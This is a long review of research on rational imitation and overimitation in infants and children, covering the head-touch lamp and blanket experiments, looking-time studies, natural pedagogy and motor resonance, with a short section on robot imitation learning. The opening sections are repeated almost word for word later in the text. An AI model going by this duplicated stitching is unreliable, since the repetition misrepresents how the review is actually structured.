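# Rational imitation and overimitation in children: how observers tell means from goals and conventions

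## How can an observer tell a means from a goal or a convention?

Children learn much of what they know about objects by watching other people use them, and psychologists have argued for about a century over how this copying works. Two findings from the early 2000s changed the argument. In the first, called rational imitation, infants appeared to copy an odd way of doing something mainly when the demonstrator had been free to do it the ordinary way. In the second, called overimitation, older children copied steps that they could see did nothing. It seems strange that infants would copy more selectively than preschoolers. Both findings raise the problem of how an observer works out why somebody did something from watching them do it.

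Suppose a child watches an adult tap the lid of a wooden box with her knuckles, lift the lid and take out a toy. The tap could be a necessary cause, if it releases a catch inside the lid. It could be a response to a constraint the child cannot see, such as a weak grip that means she has to loosen lids before lifting them. It could be a convention, if people in her nursery always knock before opening a box. It could be a goal in itself, if she simply likes the sound. Or it could be an accident, if her knuckles hit the lid as she reached for its edge.

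Each of these readings predicts what the child saw, a tap followed by an open box. The child may find some of them likelier than others to begin with, but the demonstration gives no evidence for one over another. They make different predictions only in situations the child has not yet seen.

| Reading of the tap | When the adult would tap again | What a child who wants only the toy should do |
|---|---|---|
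| Needed cause | Whenever this box is shut | Tap |
| Response to a hidden constraint | For as long as the constraint lasts | Tap only if the same constraint binds the child |
| Convention | When she opens boxes among people who expect it | Skip the tap, at the risk of a frown |
| Wanted for itself | Whenever she feels like it, toy or no toy | Skip the tap |
| Slip | Only by accident | Skip the tap |

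A child who cannot tell whether tapping is needed to open the box loses little by tapping, because it takes only a second and the box may stay shut without it.

### The terms

A goal is the outcome or action that the observer thinks the demonstrator is pursuing for its own sake in the task at hand. A means is an action someone does to bring about the goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, offers a rough test for telling them apart, which is whether you would still expect the action if the goal did not need it. People pull the cork from a wine bottle to get at the wine, so you would not expect them to do it if the bottle were empty. If an adult keeps tapping boxes that are already open, the tapping is probably not a means of opening them.

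A convention is a way of acting that a group expects of its members even though another way would work as well. Király, Csibra and Gergely give the example of cutlery in *Beyond rational imitation*. Eating with the hands is easier and children prefer it, yet many cultures insist on the fork. Csibra's test gives an awkward answer here, because the fork is a means of getting food to the mouth, but the choice of a fork over fingers is conventional. The same action can be both a means and a convention at different levels of description.

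Imitation means reproducing the demonstrator's actions as well as the result, while emulation means reproducing the result by whatever actions the observer chooses. If a demonstrator taps a box and then opens it to get a toy, a child who imitates does both, but a child who emulates may just open the box. The tap is an irrelevant step if it has no causal effect on getting the toy. *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reserves the word overimitation for copying irrelevant steps that the observer could have perceived were useless, such as tapping a lid that was never fastened. It excludes copying a clumsy method that works, such as pressing a light switch with your elbow.

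That restriction depends on how much the observer can see. An action is causally opaque when an observer cannot see how, or whether, it produces the result. If the box is solid wood, the child cannot see whether it has a catch inside, so copying the tap is ordinary learning about how the box works. If the box is glass and no catch is visible, copying the tap needs some other explanation.

Finally, ostensive cues are signals that show the observer a demonstration is meant for them, such as eye contact, calling their name or the sing-song speech adults use with babies. Children are sensitive to at least one of these cues from very early on. Csibra describes a study in which 17 newborns, one to five days old, saw a face looking straight at them beside a face looking away. All but two looked longer at the face with the direct gaze.

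### The principle of rational action

People interpret most actions without effort, so they must be adding something to what they see. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *Obsessed with goals*, call the task an inverse problem, one in which the evidence fits too many answers. A friend who pours water into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and an observer may be unable to tell which from the pouring alone. Vision poses the same problem, because countless arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the retina. The visual system narrows them down by assuming, among other things, that light comes from above, which is usually true but occasionally misleads.

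They compare three assumptions an observer could use to identify an action's goal. The first is that an action aims at whatever it produced before. This is fast, but it doesn't help with new actions, and it can't explain why a man running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus rather than to sweat, since running has made him sweat just as reliably. The second is that the other person wants what the observer would want if she were doing the same thing. This works as long as the other person resembles her and she could perform the action herself. The third is that the action is an efficient way to reach its goal.

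The efficiency assumption is called the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states that a goal explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that reality allows. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) replaces "justifiable" with an easier test, whether the action is the most efficient means available. If *a* is the action, *g* the goal and *c* the constraints of the situation, the reading "she did *a* in order to get *g*" is acceptable only if no other action that *c* allows would achieve *g* more efficiently. An observer who knows two of the three can therefore infer the third, or at least narrow it down.

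Infants cannot report what they expect, so experimenters time how long they look. Infants look for less and less time at an event they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and tend to look longer when a new event goes against their expectations. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with 12-month-olds. The infants watched a screen on which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two endings, one in which the small circle made the same jump and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump. Because they had already watched the circle jump many times, a preference for novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight path.

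A control group saw the same jumps and the same endings, but during habituation the rectangle stood behind the moving shape and blocked nothing, so the jump was never an efficient way to get across. These infants showed no such preference at test, which rules out a general surprise at jumping or a general liking for straight lines as the explanation. Follow-up work found the same pattern at nine months.

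Later experiments, which Csibra reviews, tested the other two inferences, to the goal and to the constraint, in 12-month-olds. To test the first, experimenters showed infants a large ball that chased a small one and took a detour around a gap too narrow for it, but did not show the end of the chase. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When they revealed the end of the chase, infants looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small one than if it stopped beside it. To test the second, they showed infants a ball jumping behind a screen that hid whatever lay beneath the jump. When they removed the screen, infants looked longer at an empty floor than at an obstacle. The infants had apparently inferred a reason for the jump, much as an observer might assume that a hidden constraint explains the tap.

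One of the studies in Csibra's review closely resembles the tapped-box case. Woodward and Sommerville showed 12-month-olds two transparent boxes with a different toy in each. A hand touched one box, opened it and took the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the box that now held the original toy. So they took the touch as a step toward getting that toy. When the toys were in front of the boxes, where opening a lid could not help anyone reach them, infants formed no such expectation from the same hand movements.

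The infant doesn't need to attribute desires to the circle to do any of this. Csibra and Gergely stress in their 1998 paper that the infant needs only the obstacle, the end point and the path. But efficiency is easy to judge on a screen with two shapes and one obstacle, and harder to judge in a real adult's actions. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, objects that nobody can rank an adult's options without knowing what that adult is able to do, and that children of two and a half still have trouble with this. I take the looking-time results as good evidence that infants are sensitive to efficiency in simple scenes by their first birthday, but as much weaker evidence about how they interpret a person's odd behaviour.

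## How can an observer tell a means from a goal or a convention?

Children learn much of what they know about objects by watching other people use them, and psychologists have argued for about a century over how this copying works. Two findings from the early 2000s changed the argument. One was rational imitation, in which infants appeared to copy an odd way of doing something mainly when the demonstrator had been free to do it the ordinary way. The other was overimitation, in which older children copied steps that they could see did nothing. Strangely, infants seem more selective than preschoolers. Both findings involve the problem of working out why someone did something by watching them do it.

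Suppose a child watches an adult tap the lid of a box, lift the lid and take out a toy. The tap could be necessary to open the box, if it releases a catch inside the lid. It could be her response to a constraint that the child cannot see. Perhaps she has a weak grip and has to loosen lids before she can lift them. It could be a convention, if people in her nursery always knock before they open a box. The tap could be her goal, if she simply likes the sound. Or it could be a slip, if her hand accidentally hit the lid as she reached for the edge.

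Each of these readings predicts what the child saw, a tap followed by an open box. The child may find some of them likelier than others to begin with, but the demonstration gives no further reason to choose between them. Their predictions differ only for situations that the child has not yet seen.

| Reading of the tap | When the adult would tap again | What a child who wants only the toy should do |
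|---|---|---|
| Needed cause | Whenever this box is shut | Tap |
| Response to a hidden constraint | For as long as the constraint lasts | Tap only if the same constraint binds the child |
| Convention | When she opens boxes among people who expect it | Skip the tap, at the risk of a frown |
| Wanted for itself | Whenever she feels like it, toy or no toy | Skip the tap |
| Slip | Only by accident | Skip the tap |

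A child who cannot tell whether tapping the box helps open it loses little by tapping, since a tap takes only a second and skipping it may leave the box shut.

### The terms

A goal is the outcome or action that the observer thinks the demonstrator is pursuing for its own sake in the task at hand. A means is an action that someone does because it brings about the goal. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) offers a rough test: if an action is a means, you would not expect it when the goal does not need it. If an adult keeps tapping boxes that are already open, for example, the tap is probably not a means of opening them.

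A convention is a way of acting that a group expects of its members even though another way would work as well. Király, Csibra and Gergely give the example of cutlery in *Beyond rational imitation*. Many cultures insist on the fork, although eating with the hands is easier and children prefer it. Csibra's test gives an awkward answer here because one action can be both a means and a convention at different levels of description. Using a fork is a means of getting food to the mouth, but choosing it over fingers is conventional.

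Imitation means reproducing the demonstrator's actions as well as the result, while emulation means reproducing the result by whatever actions the observer chooses. If a demonstrator taps a box and then opens it to get a toy, a child who does both is imitating, and one who just opens the box is emulating. The tap is an irrelevant step if it has no causal effect on getting the toy. In *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues use "overimitation" only for copying irrelevant steps that the observer could have perceived as useless. They distinguish this, as when a child copies a tap on an unfastened lid, from copying an inefficient method that works, such as pressing a light switch with an elbow.

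That restriction depends on how much the observer can see. Causal opacity means that an observer cannot see how, or whether, an action produces the result. If the box is solid wood, the child cannot check for a catch, and copying the tap is ordinary learning about how the box works. If the box is glass and no catch is visible, copying the tap needs some other explanation.

Ostensive cues are signals that the demonstrator is addressing the observer, such as eye contact, calling a child's name, or the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Sensitivity to eye contact, at least, starts very early. In a study Csibra describes, 15 of 17 newborns aged one to five days looked longer at a face that looked straight at them than at one that looked away.

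### The principle of rational action

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *Obsessed with goals*, call interpreting an action an inverse problem, meaning that the evidence fits too many answers. A friend who pours water into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself shows which. People still interpret most actions without effort, so they must be adding something to what they see. The same problem arises in vision. Infinitely many arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the retina, and the visual system chooses among them partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually true but occasionally misleading.

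They compare three assumptions an observer could use to infer the goal of an action. She might assume that an action aims at whatever it produced before. This is fast, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar actions, and it can't explain why a man running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus rather than to sweat, since running has made him sweat just as reliably. She might instead ask what she would want if she were doing the same thing, which works as long as the other person resembles her and she could perform the action herself. Or she might assume that people act efficiently to reach their goals.

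The efficiency assumption is the principle of rational action. Csibra and Gergely (1998) state in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that a goal explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that reality allows. Gergely and Csibra's *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) replaces "the most justifiable action" with "the most efficient means available", which is easier to test. Under this version, an observer can conclude that someone acted in order to reach a goal only if no other action possible in the situation would reach it more efficiently. Because the principle links the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation, an observer who knows two of them can work out the third, or at least narrow it down.

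The evidence came from infants watching shapes on a screen. Infants cannot report what they expect, so experimenters time how long they look. Infants look for less and less time at an event they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and tend to look longer at a new event that goes against their expectations. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with 12-month-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). The infants repeatedly saw a small circle reach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two endings, one in which the small circle made the same jump over empty space and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump. They had already seen the circle jump many times, so a preference for novelty alone should have made them look longer at the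 straight path.

Control groups saw the same endings after a slightly different habituation event, in which the rectangle stood behind the moving shape and blocked nothing, so jumping was never an efficient way to get across. These infants did not show the same pattern at test, which rules out a general surprise at jumping or a general liking for straight lines as the explanation. Follow-up work extended the main finding to nine-month-olds.

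Later experiments, which Csibra reviews, tested whether 12-month-olds could make the other two inferences, to the goal and to the constraint. In the goal experiment, a large ball chased a small one, and when the small ball slipped through a narrow gap, the large one took a detour around the barriers. The infants never saw it catch up. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When they revealed the end of the chase, infants looked longer if the large ball travelled past the small one than if it stopped beside it. In the constraint experiment, a ball jumped behind a screen that hid whatever lay beneath the jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. They had apparently inferred a reason for the jump, much as a child might suppose that something about the lid or the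 adult made the tap necessary.

In a study much like the tapped-box case, described in Csibra's review, Woodward and Sommerville showed 12-month-olds two transparent boxes with a different toy in each. A hand touched one box, opened it and took the toy. After the experimenters swapped the toys, infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the box that now held the original toy. So they saw the touch as a step toward getting that toy. When the toys were in front of the boxes, where opening a lid could not help anyone reach them, infants did not expect the hand to follow the toy.

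None of this requires the infant to attribute desires to the circle. Csibra and Gergely (1998) stress that the infant needs only the obstacle, the end point and the path. But efficiency is harder to judge in a living adult's actions than on a screen with two shapes and one obstacle. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, objects that nobody can rank an adult's options without knowing what that adult is able to do, and that children of two and a half still have difficulty with this. The looking-time results are good evidence that infants are sensitive to efficiency in simple scenes by their first birthday, but weaker evidence about how they interpret a person's odd behaviour.

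The efficiency principle also cannot always settle what an action is for. If the child can see that the lid lifts freely, the tap is not an efficient means to the toy. The child could suppose a hidden constraint, add a second goal, or decide that the tap was an accident, and efficiency alone does not choose among these. It helps least with conventions because, as Király and colleagues point out, a novice cannot work out the accepted way to use a thing from knowing what it is for. They think ostensive cues fill this gap, because an adult who catches the infant's eye and then does something odd on purpose marks the odd manner as worth learning. But eye contact may work simply by attracting attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after she looked them in the eye, but also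 after she merely shivered while looking down.

### What an imitation experiment can measure

Imitation experiments measure what children do rather than what they expect. In the demonstration, the child watches a model act on an object, and in the test phase, the child gets the object. Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, showed 14-month-olds six actions, each on a different object, without letting them touch the objects. When the infants got their turn a week later, they had to rely on their memory of what they had seen, because they had not practiced the actions.

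Such a study also needs a baseline, because infants bang, mouth and shake most things within reach. If half of them tap a box after seeing an adult tap it, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many would tap it anyway. Meltzoff therefore gave the same objects to control groups who had never seen the actions, and he included one act that infants never produced in spontaneous play. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017), two infants, or 4.9% of the baseline condition, touched a light-box with their foreheads unprompted, compared with 42% and 50% in two groups who had watched an adult do it. Another design uses a short period of free play before the demonstration as each infant's baseline. This avoids recruiting a second group, but infants may learn something about the object during the free play.

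A difference from baseline shows that the demonstration made the children act, but not why. A child may tap because she thinks the tap works, because she thinks it is the proper way, because tapping looked fun, or because she wants the adult to like her. Hoehl and colleagues add that the laboratory setting may itself encourage copying. A child who has just watched a stranger carefully perform a sequence of actions may conclude that the stranger wants to know whether she was paying attention, and copy everything to show that she was. Leaving the tap out is no easier to interpret, since the child may have judged it useless, found it too hard or forgotten it.

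Experimenters learn more by comparing two demonstrations that differ in one respect. In one well-known comparison, infants copied an adult who touched a lamp with her head more often when her hands had been free than when they were occupied. In another, children kept copying useless steps on a puzzle box even when its walls were transparent. Other studies vary whether the demonstrator stays in the room, or whether she introduces the action as a way to get something or as the way people do it.

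Even then, researchers have to state in advance what the theory predicts. Király and colleagues complain that the first account of the head-touch result made no such prediction. It held that infants who skipped the odd action were reasoning about efficiency, and that infants who copied it were too, because they must have supposed the adult had some good reason for it. No result could have counted against this account, which two of the three critics had helped to write.

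### The same problem for machines

Engineers who build robots that imitate constantly face the same problem as in the tapped box example, which is deciding which of a demonstrator's actions to copy. Csibra and Gergely give the example of a friend who leans forward, smiles at the smell of the beans and hums while making coffee. A robot learning from this friend needs a way to leave out the humming. Two broad approaches to learning from demonstrations treat this problem very differently.

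Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the demonstrator wanted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and the machine searches for behaviour that gets a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which it would have scored well. This requires an assumption about the demonstrator, usually that she comes close to getting the most reward she can, which is similar to the principle of rational action. The same ambiguity also arises here. A reward for the toy alone, with a small penalty for each movement, explains the tap if the lid has a catch, while an extra reward for tapping explains it if there is no catch. A reward of zero for everything, with no penalties, fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other.

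Behavioural cloning trains a machine to copy a demonstrator's actions without inferring the goal behind them. The machine learns a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, by predicting what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. After enough demonstrations with boxes, it predicts a tap whenever the lid is closed. The training does not distinguish a tap that frees a catch from one that follows a custom, and the policy would also reproduce a slip if it appeared often enough in the record.

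## Do infants copy an odd action only when nothing forced it?

The best-known odd action in this field, switching on a lamp with the forehead, comes from Meltzoff's study of what 14-month-olds remember after a week. An adult leaned forward from the waist and touched his forehead to the orange panel on top of a box, which lit up. A week later, eight of the 12 infants who had watched this did it too, but none of the 24 control infants did.

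Half of the control infants had never seen the box before. The rest had watched the adult hold it by the sides while he secretly lit the panel with a foot switch, so they knew about the light but had not seen the head touch. None of them leaned in, so seeing the light was apparently not enough to make infants touch the box with their heads. Meltzoff also counted near misses, in which the head came within about 10 centimetres of the panel, because some infants in bulky overalls strained towards it but could not reach it.

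Meltzoff did not report how often the infants used their hands. To avoid prompting them, he had also disconnected the light for the second visit, so an infant who pressed the panel by hand would have seen nothing happen. Some infants may have tried their heads only because their hands had not worked, although those who used their heads did so on average about three seconds into their turn.

The result was hard to reconcile with the principle of rational action, because a hand is easier to use than a forehead. Gergely, Bekkering and Kiràly (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suggested that the infants had noticed that the adult could have used his hands but didn't. They tested this by giving the adult an obvious reason not to use them.

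### The blanket experiment

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) describe the procedure more fully in an earlier conference paper, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*. Each infant sat on their mother's lap about a metre from a table. A woman on the other side said she was cold and asked a colleague for a blanket. For 13 infants, she hung it over her shoulders and left her hands in plain view, and for 14 others, she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times.

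In a pilot study with Meltzoff's flat panel, the adult's head and hair often hid the light, and some infants looked surprised a week later when they touched the box and it lit up. So the experimenters mounted a round touch lamp on top of the box, where every infant could see it come on. The infants returned after a week, sat opposite the same woman and had 20 seconds with the lamp.

When the woman's hands had been free, nine of 13 infants (69%) used their heads, close to Meltzoff's figure. When she had been holding the blanket, three of 14 (21%) did. The conference paper prints 75% and 27%, but its own counts and test statistic fit the later figures of 69% and 21%. If the blanket made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than twice in 100 experiments. But the groups were small. If one fewer infant in the first group and one more in the second had used their heads, the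 difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Every infant in both groups also touched the lamp with a hand, about twice on average. Of the 12 who copied the head touch, nine used a hand first. The lamp lit up each time, so a failed hand touch can't explain why these nine went on to use their heads.

Forgetting doesn't explain the low rate in the blanket group very well either. Of the 11 infants there who did not copy, six pointed at the woman during the test, often smiling or giggling, so they seem to have remembered what she had done with the lamp.

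### From free hands to a hidden advantage

Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants reason about why the adult used her head. Spelled out for an infant who saw her hands free, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. She wants the lamp to light up.
2. People use the most efficient means that their situation allows.
3. A hand looks easier than a head, and her hands are free.
4. She used her head all the same.
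5. So the head must have some advantage over the hand.
6. I am in the same situation as she was, so I should use my head too.

If the demonstrator is clutching a blanket, she can't use her hands, and her head is the best means she has left. That is enough to explain her choice, so it gives the infant no reason to think that using the head is a good way to work the lamp. The infant's own hands are free, so the infant can use one of them instead.

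This reasoning differs from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's earlier explanation of Meltzoff's result because it applies the efficiency principle twice, first to the woman's situation and then to the infant's own. Tomasello proposed that infants identify with the adult and so choose the same means when they have the same goal. Gergely and colleagues point out that identification alone cannot explain why the blanket mattered, because the infants saw the same person perform the same head touch in both conditions.

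The inference establishes at most that the woman had some reason to prefer her head to her hand, not what the reason was. Whether the infant should copy her depends on that reason. If a forehead makes the lamp shine longer, the infant has grounds for using one too. But if the woman's hands were free and she used her head because her wrists were sore, her reason does not apply to the infant. The infant can conclude "I should do it too" from "she had a reason" only if anybody would get the same advantage.

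Another difficulty is that most of the infants who copied the woman had just lit the lamp by hand, so they knew it didn't require the forehead. The conference paper offers two guesses about why they used their heads anyway. They may have wanted to remind the woman of her funny trick, or get her to repeat it, since she was sitting across the table. Or they may have been trying the head to find out what was so good about it.

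Jacob and Gergely (2012), in *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy*, reject the idea that infants copied the head action to discover the reason for it. They argue that lighting a lamp with your head cannot show you how that is more efficient than using your hand. That seems too strong, because an infant who tried both could notice if the head produced a brighter light. But the head had no such advantage. In a later version of the experiment, Király and colleagues found that the infants' hands always lit the lamp, while only about 68% of those who tried the head lit it that way. An infant testing both methods would have learned that the head worked less well.

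Others doubt that infants can reason like this at all. Paulus identifies three cognitive abilities that the rational account assumes and argues that current research provides no evidence of any of them in one-year-olds. The percentages show that infants responded to the blanket, or to something that changed along with it. They cannot settle the dispute, because several simpler processes might produce the same response.

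### Locked doors and tied hands

If infants are responding to constraints, the effect should appear with other actions and other obstacles. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, replaced the lamp with a toy dog and a cardboard house that had a front door and a wide chimney. An adult walked the dog up the path to the door, paused, nudged it forward twice as if testing the way, and then made it leap down the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and wide open for the others, but the dog made the same movements in both cases. When the infants got the dog, the door was always open.

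Of the 16 infants who had seen the dog go down the chimney although the door was open, 13 put it down the chimney themselves at least once in two trials, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen a locked door. As with the lamp, infants still often used the ordinary method, and those who used both routes in one trial always tried the door first.

This design has an advantage over the blanket because the obstacle is a locked door, so the infant does not have to judge what an adult can do with her arms. The result is less secure, however. Each infant saw the demonstration and had a turn, then saw it again and had another turn. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first turn, and almost all of the difference came from the second. Perhaps infants needed to see the dog take the odd route twice before they treated it as a choice. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count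 only differences in the predicted direction. Their comparison of 13 infants with seven gives a probability of about 3% on such a test, but about 7% if a difference in either direction counts.

Schwier and colleagues interpret the copying slightly differently from the original account. They think infants understand that the adult chose one plan over another and must have had a reason, even when the infants have no idea what it was. This requires less of infants than judging that the chimney is the more efficient route, but it doesn't explain why they would act on a reason they don't know. Schwier and colleagues suggest that learners sometimes need to do things the way other people do them, as with the conventional use of tools, and that noticing a free choice helps infants tell when.

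Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009), in *The Development of Rational Imitation in 9- and 12-Month-Old Infants*, reused the lamp task and varied how firmly the model's hands were constrained. Infants watched videos of the model lighting the lamp with the head while the model's hands were free, holding a blanket, or tied to the table. A control group watched the model use a hand.

Most of the 12-month-olds copied the head touch when the model's hands were free. They copied it less when her hands were tied down, but holding a blanket made no reliable difference. The infants may be right to treat the two cases differently, because a person holding a blanket can let go of it. Her hands are in a sense still available, and she has chosen to keep warm instead. Tied hands are more like the locked door, which the dog could not choose to open. On this reading, the two studies of 12-month-olds agree,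 and by 14 months infants develop the ability to treat someone's other commitments, such as keeping warm, as a constraint.

The nine-month-olds behaved the same way in all three conditions. Yet in the looking-time experiments, infants of this age had expected the shapes to act efficiently. Either they could not apply that expectation to a person with tied hands, or they could apply it but did not use it to decide what to do themselves.

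The scoring rule also affected how many infants counted as copying. When Zmyj and colleagues counted only real contact between head and lamp, they found that seven 12-month-olds they had scored as copying had used only their hands. These infants were spread almost evenly over the three conditions, so the stricter rule should have had little effect on the comparison between conditions.

The difference does not always appear. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children in two studies, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care. The children copied the head touch from memory, but the researchers found no significant difference between those who had seen the adult's hands and those who had seen a blanket cover them. The adults never said that they were cold. Without that explanation, a person wrapped in a blanket may not look like someone whose hands are busy, and the researchers suspected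 that leaving out such cues might weaken the contrast. The laboratory study also had only 10 children in one condition and 20 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Natural pedagogy

Even if the blanket effect is real, efficiency explains only why infants used their hands after seeing that the woman's hands were occupied, not why infants who had just lit the lamp by hand then bent down to light it again with their heads. Király, Csibra and Gergely came to think that the explanation lay in how the woman had treated the infant. Before each demonstration she had made sure that the infant was paying attention, which the researchers saw as the start of a lesson.

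They drew on natural pedagogy, a theory Csibra and Gergely developed in the mid-2000s. According to this theory, human infants come prepared to be taught. Ostensive cues lead them to expect something new that is worth knowing, so they can learn a method on trust, even if they understand it only later or never. They also tend to assume that the lesson applies beyond the present occasion.

An experiment by Egyed, Király and Gergely, which Jacob and Gergely describe, may illustrate this assumption. An 18-month-old watched an adult look at one new object with pleasure and at another with disgust. The adult then left, and a second adult came in and asked the child for one of the objects without looking at either. Children reliably gave the second adult the object the first had liked only if the first adult had addressed them before showing her feelings. When the first adult had not addressed them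 but asked for an object herself, they gave her the one she had liked. Children apparently took her reaction as information about which object is good if she had addressed them, and otherwise as a fact about her taste.

Applying the theory to the lamp, Király and colleagues propose that an infant who is being taught tries to learn both what the lamp does and how to use it. In their account, if the teacher's hands are busy, the infant learns that the lamp lights up when touched. The infant needs no further explanation for the head touch, because using her head was the most efficient way for the teacher to touch the lamp. If her hands are free, the need to touch the lamp doesn't explain why she used her head, so the infant also learns that this lamp is to be touched with the head.

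The infant then tries to do everything she has learned. Touching the lamp with her hand satisfies the instruction to touch it but not the instruction to use her head, so she bends down as well. This explains why infants who had already succeeded by hand went on to use their heads, which the idea of a hidden advantage could not easily explain. On this account, the head touch is closer to a convention than to a better means. Jacob and Gergely say this explicitly, although a head touch alone cannot show that an infant thinks anyone ought to do it.

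The revised account predicts that infants will copy selectively only when the demonstration is meant for them. Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants aged 14 months. In the communicative version, the woman called the infant's name, looked them in the eye and made eye contact again between head touches. In the incidental version, she came into the room, ignored the infant, sounded a buzzer to get their attention and lit the lamp with her head. A colleague behind a one-way mirror signalled with a hidden light when the infant was watching, so she never had to look. All the infants had their turn with the lamp 10 minutes later.

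| Demonstration | Copied after seeing her hands free | Copied after seeing her hands hold the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Not addressed to the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

The blanket effect reappeared only when the woman addressed the infants. Because the blanket and posture were the same in both versions, the researchers also argue against explanations based on distraction or infants' motor abilities. They conclude that infants learn the arbitrary head touch only from communicative demonstrations.

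The bottom row of the table does not fit that conclusion well. Thirteen of the 35 infants whom the woman ignored still used their heads, compared with 15 of the 34 whom she addressed. Being addressed made little difference to how many infants copied overall, but it did change whether copying depended on the state of her hands. And if infants learn no arbitrary methods from people who ignore them, it is odd that eight of the 18 ignored infants copied the head touch when the blanket gave her a reason to use her head. The theory did not predict this result, though it may be noise in a small group.

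The way infants copied suggests that they had learned something like "use your head" rather than a particular movement. Of the 28 copiers, only three first touched the lamp with the forehead, as the woman had. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, and the other eight came close without touching. The mouth touches raise some doubt, since babies put their mouths on most things. But in a second experiment the woman bent towards the lamp, stopped about two centimetres short and did not light it, and only one of 14 infants then brought their head to it. Mouthing alone would probably have produced more than that. She had addressed these infants just as warmly, so friendly attention is not enough to make infants copy; they seem to need to see the action achieve something.

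The second experiment also addressed a flaw in the first, in which the woman stayed in the room while the infant played with the lamp in the communicative version but not in the incidental one. Infants might have copied to please her or to share the joke. Király and colleagues gave two more groups the communicative demonstration with free hands and brought them back a week later. Nine of 13 infants copied when the woman was there, and nine of 18 when only a parent was. The difference was not significant, and the researchers take this as evidence that infants were mainly learning how the lamp works, not socialising. It is hard to explain why half of the infants copied in her absence if they were trying to please her. But the groups were too small to rule out that her presence helps, and in an earlier study by Király, with a harder tool, 93% of infants attempted the demonstrated method when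 the model was present and 65% when she was absent.

A harder objection to answer is that the infants whom the woman ignored were also further away. In the incidental version, infants played on the floor about two metres from the table, while in the communicative version they sat on a parent's lap about one metre away. Király and colleagues reply that infants in every condition watched for about as long, between 31 and 37 seconds on average. But an infant watching for that long from two metres away could easily notice the woman putting her head on a lamp and miss what her hands were doing with the blanket. Infants who missed the hands would copy at about the same middling rate whether her hands were free or occupied, which is roughly what happened. Jacob and Gergely report that a later study, which modified the procedure in response to a possible methodological criticism by Paulus and his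 colleagues, again found that infants tended not to copy a model who ignored them.

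## Could something simpler than reasoning explain the infants' choices?

When the woman in the lamp experiment pulled the blanket around her, she no longer had a free hand to press the lamp. Her hands had also left the table, though, and she looked rather strange. An infant could respond to either of those changes without working out why she used her head. Two rival explanations are motor resonance, which is based on where her hands were, and perceptual distraction, which is based on how she looked.

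Simpler explanations are appealing partly because they require fewer abilities of a one-year-old. Paulus argues that an infant who imitates rationally has to know what another person can do, relate that person's body parts to the infant's own, and consider what the person could have done instead. He cites experiments in which much older children struggle with each of these. Children of 20 months who watched someone put stickers on another person's body found the matching places on their own bodies only about 20% of the time. When asked whether a ball that had rolled down a forked tube could have gone anywhere else, three- and four-year-olds were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

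These tasks are harder than the lamp task in that the child has to understand a question or an instruction. Infants who bend down to the lamp must also be relating the woman's head to their own somehow, months before they could pass the sticker test. Paulus gives good reasons to doubt that infants reason through an explicit chain of inferences, but they may not need one to notice whether somebody's hands are free.

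### Motor resonance

Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering set out the motor-resonance account in two papers in 2011. (Bekkering had also co-written the original lamp study.) They proposed that watching an action partly activates the brain processes the observer would use to perform it, and that this activation is stronger if the observer already knows how to perform the action.

Some of the evidence comes from the mu rhythm, a pattern of electrical activity at the scalp that weakens when the motor system is active. *Why do infants imitate selectively?* (Langeloh, 2019) describes a study in which the rhythm weakened more when 14- to 16-month-olds watched another baby crawl than when they watched one walk. The size of the response was related to how much the infants had crawled themselves. In another study, eight-month-olds who had practised shaking a rattle responded more strongly to its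 sound than to an unfamiliar sound.

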